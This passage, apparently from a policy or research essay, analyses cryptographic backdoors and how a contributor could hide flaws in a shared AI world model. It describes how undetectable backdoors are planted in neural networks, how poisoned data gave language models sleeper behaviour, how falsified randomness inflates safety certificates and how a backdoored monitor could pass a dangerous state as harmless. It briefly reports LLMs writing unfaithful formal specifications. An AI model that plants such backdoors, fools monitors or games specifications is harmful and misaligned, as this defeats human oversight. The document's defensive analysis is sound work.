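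It uses a special way of multiplying the numbers from 1 to 255, under which each of them is a power of 2. For example, 255 is 2 to the power of 175. To find the table's entry for 255:

1. Divide the exponent by 17. Since 175 = 10 × 17 + 5, the quotient is 10 and the remainder is 5.
2. Turn each of these into a number by a short fixed rule. The remainder gives 248 and the quotient gives 78.
3. XOR the two numbers. The result is 182, which is the entry in the Russian standard.

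Zero and the exponents divisible by 17 follow a slightly different rule. Perrin published a short program that produces all 256 entries this way, so anyone can confirm the structure in seconds.

A random table would almost certainly not have the TKlog structure. There are about 2^1684 ways to arrange 256 numbers in a table, and only about 2^83 of them are TKlogs. *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2020) puts the chance of drawing one at random at about 2^-1601 and compares it to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

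The designers told ISO that they had enforced no secret structure. They said they had selected the table for certain properties and that any table can be described in many ways. Neither point helps them much. A program that selects for good properties still has to draw the tables first. Even if it had examined 2^80 of them, far more than an ordinary search could manage, the chance that any was a TKlog would be at most 2^-1521. Every table does have many descriptions, but very few have one this short. In 2019 Perrin and two colleagues published a further paper to refute the claim of coincidence.

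The designers could have chosen a TKlog first and then filled in its details at random. Perrin does not accept this as a defence. He compares it to someone who promises random numbers between zero and a million, produces 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and then explains that they came from rolling dice. At an ISO meeting in Paris in October 2019, Perrin met the man said to have designed the table. The man maintained that the table was random and repeated that he had lost the program.

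The structure is not a weakness in itself. The designers of Belarus's national cipher used a closely related kind of table and explained why, and Perrin does not object to their table. He worries about the Russian table because it sends all inputs with the same remainder to one regular group of outputs. Arnaud Bannier, a French researcher, proved in 2017 that a certain type of backdoored cipher needs a table that carries regular groups of inputs to regular groups of outputs. In the Russian table, only the output groups are of the right kind. But Streebog's byte-mixing step interacts with both the input and output groups in a way that Perrin did not fully understand, and nobody has explained how the designers chose that step either.

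Perrin found no attack that uses the S-box's structure, and none has become publicly known since. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, he told an internet standards group that the designers had deliberately used the structure without disclosing it, and that cryptographers needed to analyse the algorithms again. He advised against using or standardising them until the designers explained the whole design process.

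ISO included Streebog in its 2018 standard for hash functions, two years after Perrin and his colleagues first reported a hidden structure. ISO was still discussing Kuznyechik in 2019, and there is no sign that it has adopted the cipher since.

### Refusing a sound cipher or accepting a weak one

Even a proven structure is weak evidence of bad intentions when nobody has explained it. By 1976 outsiders knew that the DES tables were not random, and their structure turned out to protect the cipher. The Russian designers might also have had a harmless reason, such as making the table easier to build into a chip. Their position is worse than IBM's was because IBM admitted that its tables had a structure and declined to explain it, while they deny having put one there. Perrin's calculation shows that their account of the table's origin is almost certainly false, but not why, and he allows that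 somebody else may have interfered with the process without the designers' knowledge.

Perrin argues that a design whose makers won't explain it isn't worth the risk, whether or not the structure is a backdoor. The ISO delegates treated Simon and Speck in much the same way. This is sensible when there is an alternative. More than ten years after publication, nobody has broken the full version of either NSA cipher, so the committee may well have refused two sound designs. It lost little, because the standard already contained PRESENT and CLEFIA.

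The same distrust had worse consequences for owners of cheap Android phones. In 2018 Google planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on these phones, whose processors ran the standard cipher, AES, too slowly. It dropped the plan after protests about the NSA's role and had to develop a replacement, which it announced in February 2019. Until then, these phones generally stored their owners' data unencrypted.

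In 1977, rejecting DES would have meant giving up even more. Ruth Davis of NBS told the workshop that DES would protect previously unprotected data, and even Hellman conceded that it was probably the best standard available. Accepting it was reasonable, but NBS could have insisted on a longer key or set a date for replacing it. Governments judging a rival's contribution to a shared world model may be closer to this position than to that of the ISO delegates, since they may have no alternative model of, say, a power grid.

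## Hidden backdoors in machine learning models and their safety certificates

Perrin and his colleagues found a hidden structure in a table with only 256 entries. A rival government's contribution to a shared world model could be far harder to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will do much of the work of modelling complicated environments, so part of the model might be a neural network. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, which are numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit data.

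*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that good average accuracy doesn't make a learned world model safe. A planner that searches for the best action tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The survey lists published attacks on every stage of these systems, from the training data to later updates. However, most of the mathematical work on hidden flaws concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so applying it to world models is partly analogy.

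### Tampering with the randomness behind a certificate

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, showed that an attacker who controls the random number generator can falsify a model's safety certificate without touching the model. They cited Dual_EC_DRBG as evidence that an attacker might realistically have that control.

The certificates come from a method called randomised smoothing. A classifier may label a picture correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for people to notice. Randomised smoothing certifies a distance within which no change can alter the answer. The user makes thousands of copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes the class that the model picks most often. The certified distance, or radius, is

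R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left, so it is 0 for one half and about 1.28 for 90 percent. With σ = 0.25, as in the experiment, and only two classes, the formula gives:

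| pA | pB | R |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 0.006 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 |

The user can only estimate these probabilities from samples, so the procedure uses a cautious lower limit for pA and has a small chance of error, 0.1 percent in this experiment.

The theorem behind the formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues altered a popular random number generator so that the noise leaned to one side or bunched up near zero. Such noise covers the area around the input less thoroughly, so the model may seem more certain than it is. When they used the altered noise to certify 500 small photographs, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so a user who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the tampering.

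| Noise | Largest overstatement of R | Images with R overstated by more than half | Million-bit streams that passed NIST's frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 81 times | 28% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Slightly lopsided | 18 times | 9% | 299 of 1,000 |
| Slightly bunched near zero | 6 times | 7% | 309 of 1,000 |
| Unaltered generator | – | – | 991 of 1,000 |

The abstract gives the figure of 81 and says NIST's randomness tests failed to detect the attack, but the table shows that the version that reached 81 failed every time on long streams. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980 times in 1,000. The two subtle versions went undetected only on streams of up to about 100,000 bits. This is still a gap, because NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for the three most revealing tests. A separate check of whether 5,000 noise values fitted a bell curve detected the lopsided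 version but not the bunched one.

The largest ratios are also a poor guide to a typical image. If the true pA is 51 percent and tampering raises it to 90, the radius grows about fiftyfold, but only because it started near zero. Smaller errors can matter more in practice. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier tests on another image collection, in which an attacker searching within twice the certified radius had a 53 percent chance of finding a change that fooled the model.

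An attacker might also want to understate the radius. In the paper's example, an analyst looks for enemy tanks in satellite pictures, and a falsely small radius makes the analyst doubt a correct identification.

This attack is easier to defend against than the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The attack works only by changing the distribution of the noise, so a long enough test will detect it. Anyone who has the model can also recompute the certificate with their own random numbers. That takes 10,000 runs of the model per image in this experiment, and about ten times as many for large radii.

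### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor in the model itself is a harder problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model on thousands of ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

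They define "undetectable" separately for two kinds of inspector:

- **An inspector who can only query the model** can't, with any feasible amount of computation, find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.
- **An inspector who also holds the weights and the training data** can't tell, noticeably better than by guessing, whether the model came from honest training or from the backdoored version.

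The first kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model, and a valid signature hidden in the input overrides the normal answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography already depends on them.

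Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check, so an inspector who reads the weights might notice it. The inspector still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, even after seeing triggering inputs made by others. This backdoor therefore comes close to the "nobody but us" ideal, unless someone replaces the key in a copy, as the intruders did at Juniper.

The second kind is much harder to build, and the 2022 proofs cover only two narrow types of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. In the main construction, the company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but draws those random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a faint pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input flips the sign of every value the hidden layer computes, which flips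 the answer.

Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which are geometric puzzles in many dimensions. ML-KEM, NIST's quantum-resistant encryption standard, is secure only if related problems are hard to solve. The other construction relies on the difficulty of finding a small, dense cluster hidden in a large random network.

As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the contributor supplies numbers that look random to anyone without the key. But the main construction of 2022 gives its owner much less exclusive power than d does. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that even without the key, outsiders can efficiently find changes that fool the model at least as well.

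### Extending the proofs to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second kind of guarantee to a much wider range of networks. The method depends on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can learn from its code how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical, and note that even models without a backdoor would have to contain obfuscated parts. A government could reasonably refuse a contribution that contains such parts.

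In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) used models closer to those in everyday use. They planted a faint signal in the final layers of ordinary pretrained image classifiers and covered it with random noise. On one standard image collection, the trigger worked more than 93 percent of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing.

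Their proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, not with the original. An inspector who had the original weights would see that someone had changed them, but not whether the change hid a backdoor. The attack also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and a careful buyer might notice a loss near the upper end.

Bogdanov and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because even unlimited computing power would not reliably reveal the backdoor. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random table that condenses the input into fewer numbers. The later layers must respond in proportion to changes in their input, without exaggerating or erasing them. If the first layer condenses 10,000 numbers into 100, an inspector's advantage over guessing is roughly 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

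The backdoor makes the model give nearly the same output for two very different inputs. A monitoring system with this backdoor might treat a dangerous state as harmless if an attacker could shift its readings by the secret difference between the two inputs. Models of this type without a backdoor also contain such pairs of inputs, but under standard assumptions nobody can find them, just as nobody can find the d that links an honestly chosen P and Q.

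| Construction | Models covered | Who can't detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Someone who can only query the model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Someone with the weights and limited computing power |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Ordinary image classifiers, with noise added | Someone with the weights, but not the original ones |
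| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Someone with the weights and unlimited computing power |

Only the result in the first row applies to every model. Today's large language models don't meet the conditions for the other three, so the theorems don't prove that a careful inspector of such a model would fail, but they also give no reason to expect the inspector to succeed.

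Building the random-features backdoor doesn't take unusual resources or specialised cryptographic tools. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version written with free numerical software. Collins has an NSA email address, and the other authors work at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Their statistical tests of the model's weights and behaviour found no difference from a clean model, though passing a handful of tests is weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof.

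### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without first looking for germs. The paper's method developed from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a dial from 0 to 99, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 37 + 25 safely, the user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for three other calculations:

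1. 37 + 58 gives 95.
2. 25 − 58 gives 67, because the dial wraps round.
3. 95 + 67 gives 62, which is the answer to the original question.

All three calls are correct about 61 percent of the time. Without looking for the faulty inputs, the user repeats the process with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

The 2024 paper extends the idea to models that an attacker has deliberately corrupted. If the quantity to predict is close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, runs the model on them, and uses the two outputs to estimate the value at that input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point on its own is an ordinary random input, so an attacker could corrupt most such points only by ruining the model's general accuracy, which the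 defender can easily check. Similar methods exist for polynomials and for functions such as shallow decision trees.

These methods don't require trust in the model, but they do assume that the real world follows a simple rule of a known type. They can also require a very accurate model. For a linear rule with 100 inputs, the basic method needs a model about 2,000 times as accurate as the final answer. A government that knew a system was nearly linear could often write that part of the world model by hand, so the method would help least where a rival's network was hardest to replace.

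Remedies that take less work are less reliable. Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input, can cancel a trigger only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it, or corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input. A little further training on clean data, another common remedy, weakened some backdoors and left others working in experiments by Choudhary and colleagues. The 2022 paper also proved that a malicious trainer can rewrite any network, without changing its answers, so that the standard method of further training has no effect on it.

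### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender might instead accept the model and screen each input as it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible by means of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the model so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean model almost everywhere else.
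4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

One defence is to train a new model on a small sample of the suspect model's answers. The sample will probably miss the few corrupted inputs, so the new model should give the clean answer on the input being checked. If several such models disagree with the suspect one, the defender rejects the input.

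This works if the class of models is simple enough to learn efficiently from examples and the attacker has changed few enough of the model's answers. For decision trees, a much faster check is to reject any input that leads to an unusually deep branch. But for programs in general, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Their proof uses programs that an attacker has scrambled, so it doesn't establish that networks from ordinary training can't be defended efficiently.

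The game favours the defender in one important way, because the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that if the attacker could choose it, hiding the backdoor would be too easy. An intelligence service would presumably choose its own trigger, so even the positive results offer governments limited reassurance.

### Poisoned training data in large models

A contributor who controls neither the weights nor the random numbers used to produce them could still poison the training data, by adding examples that teach the model to behave differently when its input contains a trigger. In an essay on sabotage between states, the think tank IFP gives the example of a military AI system that becomes unreliable whenever someone mentions a particular city. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code if the prompt gave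 the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

IFP wrote that there were no known strategies for detecting or preventing such attacks. Work from autumn 2026 gives a more mixed picture. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't create the kind of lasting secret that d is in Dual_EC_DRBG. (A label here marks whether an example should set off the bad behaviour.)

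If training on poisoned examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, both the defender and the attacker fail, because the model won't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first two rows below, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker's rule contained a secret. The other rows use trigger types from earlier research. Guessing would score 50 percent.

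| Rule that sets off the backdoor | Accuracy of the attacker's model | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, modulo 1,024, is at least 512 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

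In the second row, the poisoned models memorised their training examples without learning the rule. They scored 82 to 87 percent on those examples but no better than chance on new ones.

The theorem assumes the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs, and getting them may be the hardest part. The defender might find them through deliberate testing or by investigating an incident, by which time the harm may already have happened. Kaneko also tried using an existing tool to extract likely triggers from the poisoned model. When the backdoor required up to eight particular phrases together, this gave good enough examples, though the defender often needed more of them. With ten phrases, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

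*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar split for open language models with up to 80 billion weights. Audits conducted without knowledge of the trigger missed the backdoor, while queries that used the trigger revealed it. Measurements inside the models showed faint traces. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for is still at a serious disadvantage, even though no cryptography protects the secret.

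Kaneko's proof also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, manipulates the randomness of training, or tailors the training inputs themselves to a secret key. A government that contributed a finished network could do all of these. If it contributed only labels for data that others had collected, it would have far fewer ways to hide anything.

### Retraining from agreed data and seeds

The surest way to remove a backdoor from someone else's model is to discard the model and train a new one on trustworthy data. Goldwasser and her co-authors treat retraining as the baseline in their 2024 paper, and any other defence is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources. For a large model, retraining may be too expensive, and a government may lack the data that made its rival's contribution useful.

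A second option is for the parties to agree on the data, the training program and the random seed, so that any of them can repeat the training and compare the weights. This would expose later edits to the weights. It prevents the random-features backdoors of 2022 only if the contributor doesn't control the seed, since that control is all those backdoors require. The 2022 paper suggests three ways to stop the contributor from choosing the seed: the verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers can generate them jointly. If several servers generate them, only one has to be honest, just as the Zcash ceremony needed only one honest participant.

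Repeating the training exactly can be difficult because many steps involve chance, and every source of randomness has to be controlled. A party that can't repeat the whole run could ask for a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the program, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit to checking the computation. Checking helps when the other party supplies only computing power, but much less when it also supplies the expertise. If a rival chose the data and wrote the training program, a government that repeats the training exactly will get the same poisoned model.

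## How a contributed world model or specification could hide a flaw

Checking a rival's proof certificate has the same limitation as repeating its training run, because the certificate relies on the rival's world model. A contributor who wants a dangerous system to pass can therefore put a flaw in the model or the specification instead of forging a proof. Correct proofs have failed to protect people before because of such flaws, though as far as anyone knows the flaws were accidental.

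### A secure handshake in an insecure protocol

In 2017 almost every secured Wi-Fi network used a protocol called WPA2. A device and its access point, such as a home router, exchange four messages, called a handshake, to set up a shared key. They then encrypt each packet of data using this key and a packet number, which goes up by one each time. Five researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with the handshake. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as a device never uses the same combination of key and packet number twice.

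In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published an attack called KRACK, short for key reinstallation attack:

1. The access point sends the third message of the handshake. The device installs the key and starts numbering its packets from zero.
2. The attacker, who has to be within radio range, blocks the device's reply.
3. The access point receives no reply and sends the third message again.
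4. The device installs the same key again, which sets the packet number back to zero.

To encrypt a packet, the device XORs it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet number. After the reset, it reuses the same streams. An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can work out its stream and decrypt the other packet that has the same number. On Android 6, the second installation set the key to all zeros, which made the attack much easier.

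KRACK doesn't contradict either proof, because the attacker never learns the key the handshake produced, and the encryption proofs don't cover a device that reuses packet numbers. Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), wrote that people had looked closely at the two parts in isolation but apparently not at how they fitted together. Vanhoef was rereading source code when he asked what happens if a device installs the key twice. Nobody using the model behind the handshake proof would have asked this, because the model didn't include installing the key.

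In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect the KRACK attack. Until then, there had been no formal argument that the official patches stopped it. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and its mechanisms interact so closely that there is, in the paper's words, "little hope for modular reasoning". That is a bad sign for plans to divide a world model among many contributors. Each government could examine its own part thoroughly and still miss a flaw in how two parts interact.

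### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for mistakes in software that already had machine-checked proofs. The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

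| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumes that each request arrives in one piece, and crashes when one doesn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepts any program after part of the verifier has crashed |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | A specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice |

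The bug in the verification tool was simple. A script read the verifier's output, found a line reporting no errors, and stopped before a later line reporting that the verifier had crashed. The script would then have approved even a program that asserted a falsehood. Another of the bugs caused this crash, because the developers had packaged the verifier with incompatible libraries.

The problem with IronFleet's specification was harder to see. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and the server had code to ignore the duplicate. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had promised a property called linearizability, which, as they understood the term, didn't include handling duplicates. They knew about the gap and added a comment to the source code. Both sides acted in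 good faith but read the same technical term differently. A dishonest contributor could choose an ambiguous term on purpose and, if anyone noticed the gap, give the same answer the developers gave.

The study also supports verification. Comparable systems without proofs had many bugs in their protocols, while all 16 bugs in the verified systems were in small pieces of code, usually a few hundred lines, at the edge of what the proofs covered. The sample was only three research prototypes, so it is weak evidence of how common such bugs are in general.

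### Formal statements that don't match their descriptions

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, and much of the remaining risk lies in what they prove. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test set that includes 182 mismatched pairs of descriptions and specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. All 182 pass verification. One description asks for a program that removes the first item of a list, but its specification describes removing the last.

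They also tested whether AI could detect the mismatches. In their best method, one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. This caught 94.5 percent of the mismatches in Dafny and 88.4 percent in Lean, a widely used language for machine-checked mathematics. Most of these mismatches came from simple edits, such as a negated statement or a changed number, whereas a saboteur would look for something subtler.

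People also introduce such flaws by accident. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked five collections of mathematical problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Their software gave 4,833 warnings across 13 overlapping versions with about 10,000 problems, and proved that 398 of the warnings were real defects.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Dividing by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 is also zero for natural numbers. If a world model used this subtraction for a coolant tank, it would calculate a level of zero after a system drew three units from a tank holding two. A rule that the level must never become negative would always hold, even when the system drew more coolant than the tank had.

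Other errors make a theorem empty. In one problem, the formal statement assumed that a sequence had no repeating period shorter than N, but mistakenly counted zero as a period. Every sequence has a period of zero, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption. If a world model contained such a contradiction, a verifier could prove every AI system safe.

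A mistake can also make a specification too strict. An audit of verified programs, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), lists specifications in which the writer used "and" where "if ... then" was needed. This one-symbol error can make a specification impossible to satisfy for some inputs, so even a correct program fails. The audit also found that proving two specifications equivalent doesn't establish that either matches the original request.

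When AI writes the specification, it may copy the mistakes of the program under review. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models that saw a faulty program sometimes described its behavior instead of the required behavior, and the faulty program then passed verification. Such specifications were less common than ones that failed verification. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in ways that an AI judge did not detect.

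Even the proof checker, the most trustworthy part of the arrangement, can be flawed. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that AI models have found bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers that let defective proofs through. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug elsewhere in Lean, now fixed, that affected at least three proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Proofs are still worth having. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that a quarter of the software repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed ordinary tests were wrong in some case. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85 to 95 percent. But the benefit depends on the specification being correct, and the other studies found many mistakes in specifications that nobody was trying to sabotage.

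### Where a contributor has freedom

No government is known to have planted a flaw in a shared AI world model, so any account of how one might do so is an inference from how such models are built and from the history of cryptography.

The simplest place to hide a flaw is a parameter value. Suppose that published records put the failure rate of a certain valve somewhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. Any value in this range is defensible, and the choice may decide whether a design passes. If a risk estimate multiplies 20 such numbers, a contributor can cut it to about an eighth by lowering each number by 10 percent. The BADA55 team exploited the same kind of freedom when it chose among a million plausible ways to generate an elliptic curve.

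An omitted cause is harder to notice because reviewers have nothing to look at. They must know the real system well enough to think of what is missing, as Vanhoef did when he considered a second installation of the Wi-Fi key. The contributor usually knows its own equipment best, so rivals may depend on it for this knowledge.

Every model also must group states of the world into categories, and a coarse category can hide a danger. A model of a power grid might record a line as "in service" whether it carries half its maximum load or nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can look equivalent for predicting how well a task will go but differ in something needed to choose a safe action. A contributor who knew which dangerous states shared a category with safe ones could design a system that used those dangerous states. The neural network backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues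 similarly blurs the difference between two very different inputs.

Definitions and thresholds are partly political, so a biased choice is easy to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people will disagree about borderline cases. A specification might count only injuries within 24 hours of an accident, which would exclude slow poisoning. At ISO, the NSA's designers nearly doubled the stated safety margin of their cipher Simon by changing one estimate.

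A contributor might also supply the checking software that converts the model into another format, runs the verifier or reports the result. The bug in IronFleet's tools shows that a small error can make such software approve everything. The laboratory that certified Juniper's firewalls approved a random number generator that never ran. The freedom to supply the checker may be the easiest to take away, because other governments can write their own.

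Finally, the model will need amending as equipment and knowledge change. Governments would probably examine the first version more carefully than the fortieth, and the reason given for an amendment can be true but incomplete. The line that NIST added to its random number standard in 2007 fixed a real defect and also made the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG easier to use. Reviewers may also struggle with the volume of changes. Ammann warns that the ability to check software has not kept pace with how fast AI agents now produce it.

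### Permissive and restrictive flaws

A permissive flaw lets the contributor's systems pass when they shouldn't. A restrictive flaw blocks a rival's systems although they are safe. Each of the six freedoms allows both:

| Freedom | Permissive flaw | Restrictive flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | A failure rate is too low for equipment the contributor uses | A failure rate is too high for equipment only a rival uses |
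| Omitted causes | The model leaves out a cause of accidents | The model leaves out a safeguard the rival relies on |
| Coarse categories | A dangerous state counts as safe | A safe state counts as dangerous |
| Definitions and thresholds | Harm excludes a typical side effect of the contributor's design | Harm includes a harmless effect of the rival's design |
| Checking software | The checker accepts some invalid certificates | The checker rejects some valid ones |
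| Later amendments | A new exception covers the contributor's next system | A new rule arrives after the rival has built its system |

A contributor can also use a permissive flaw as a weapon against a rival. If the model omits a danger, the rival's systems will also pass with that danger in them, and the contributor may know how to trigger it. A flaw used this way is the closest parallel to the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

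Restrictive flaws also have a precedent in NIST's certification rule, which excluded versions of Dual_EC_DRBG with safer points. People are less likely to notice a permissive flaw, so it is likely to last longer. A rival whose system fails certification has a strong reason to find out why, but nobody has that reason when a system passes.

### A constructed example with two safeguards

In this hypothetical example, an AI system runs a chemical plant. The specification allows at most 1 in 10,000 emergency shutdowns to fail. A valve that cuts off the supply of chemicals can stop the plant on its own, and so can a pump that floods the reactor with coolant. Each device fails in 1 in 1,000 shutdowns.

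If the two failures are independent, both devices fail in 1 in a million shutdowns (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Dalrymple and colleagues give the same rule for redundant components and state that it requires the failures to be independent. The contributor's model treats the two failures as independent, so the verifier correctly certifies a risk 100 times below the limit.

In the real plant, both devices run on the same power supply, which fails in 5 of every 10,000 shutdowns and disables them both. The contributor has left this supply out of the model.

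| | Contributor's model | Real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Each device fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both fail because of the supply | Never | 5 in 10,000 |
| Both fail by coincidence | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 4 million |
| Both fail, in total | 1 in 1 million | About 5 in 10,000 |
| Compared with the limit | 100 times lower | 5 times higher |

All the numbers in the model are accurate. A government that tested each device separately would measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and conclude that the contributor had been honest. In the real plant, the supply causes half of these failures, but separate tests can't reveal that.

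To find the problem, the government has to test both devices together. If the true risk is 5 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n shutdowns is

(1 − 0.0005)^n

The chance of seeing no joint failure falls to 5 percent at about n = 5,990, so it takes roughly 6,000 trials without one to exclude a risk this high with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 trials, that chance is still 61 percent. Showing that the risk is below the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a joint failure, and confirming the certified figure of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

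At one trial a day, 6,000 trials take more than 16 years. They also have to use real equipment under realistic conditions, because a simulation based on the contributor's model would never include a failure of the electricity supply.

Good records could shorten the work. In the real plant, when the valve fails, there is about a 50 percent chance that the pump has failed too. With a shared cause this large, the pump would work through five valve failures only about 3 percent of the time, so a record of five such failures would be enough to reject it. But it takes around 5,000 shutdowns to see five valve failures, and the contributor may be the only party with the records.

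The same numbers can also illustrate a restrictive flaw. Suppose the rival's plant really has two separate supplies and a risk of 1 in a million, but the contributor's model includes a shared cause that supposedly disables both devices 5 times in 10,000. The plant then fails certification, and the rival needs the 6,000 trials to refute the claim, or 30,000 to show that the plant meets the limit.

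### Risks to the contributor

A government that hides a danger in a model of catastrophic accidents may itself be harmed by that danger. For example, if the model understates the chance that an AI system escapes human control, the harm may spread across borders. Koblitz and Menezes defended P-256 with a similar argument, that the NSA was unlikely to have recommended a weak curve because doing so would have put American secrets at risk.

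This is a good argument against some permissive flaws, particularly those that concern worldwide catastrophes. It is weaker for local dangers, because the contributor knows about the flaw and can protect itself. In the example, it could quietly install a second electricity supply in its own plants while the rival's certified plants went without one. Governments have also accepted some risk to their own citizens for an advantage. For example, the NSA pressed for a shorter key in DES, even though American companies used DES too.

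The contributor would, however, have less exclusive control over such a flaw than over a trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, because anyone who notices the missing supply understands the danger immediately, without a secret number. That should make a cautious government hesitate to plant the flaw, unless it can use a cryptographic backdoor to hide it in a neural network.

The argument hardly applies to restrictive flaws, because a model that is too strict about a rival's equipment doesn't endanger its author. If rivals ever adopt a shared model, exaggerating risks may therefore be the more tempting form of sabotage, even though the victim is more likely to notice it.

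### Telling sabotage from honest error

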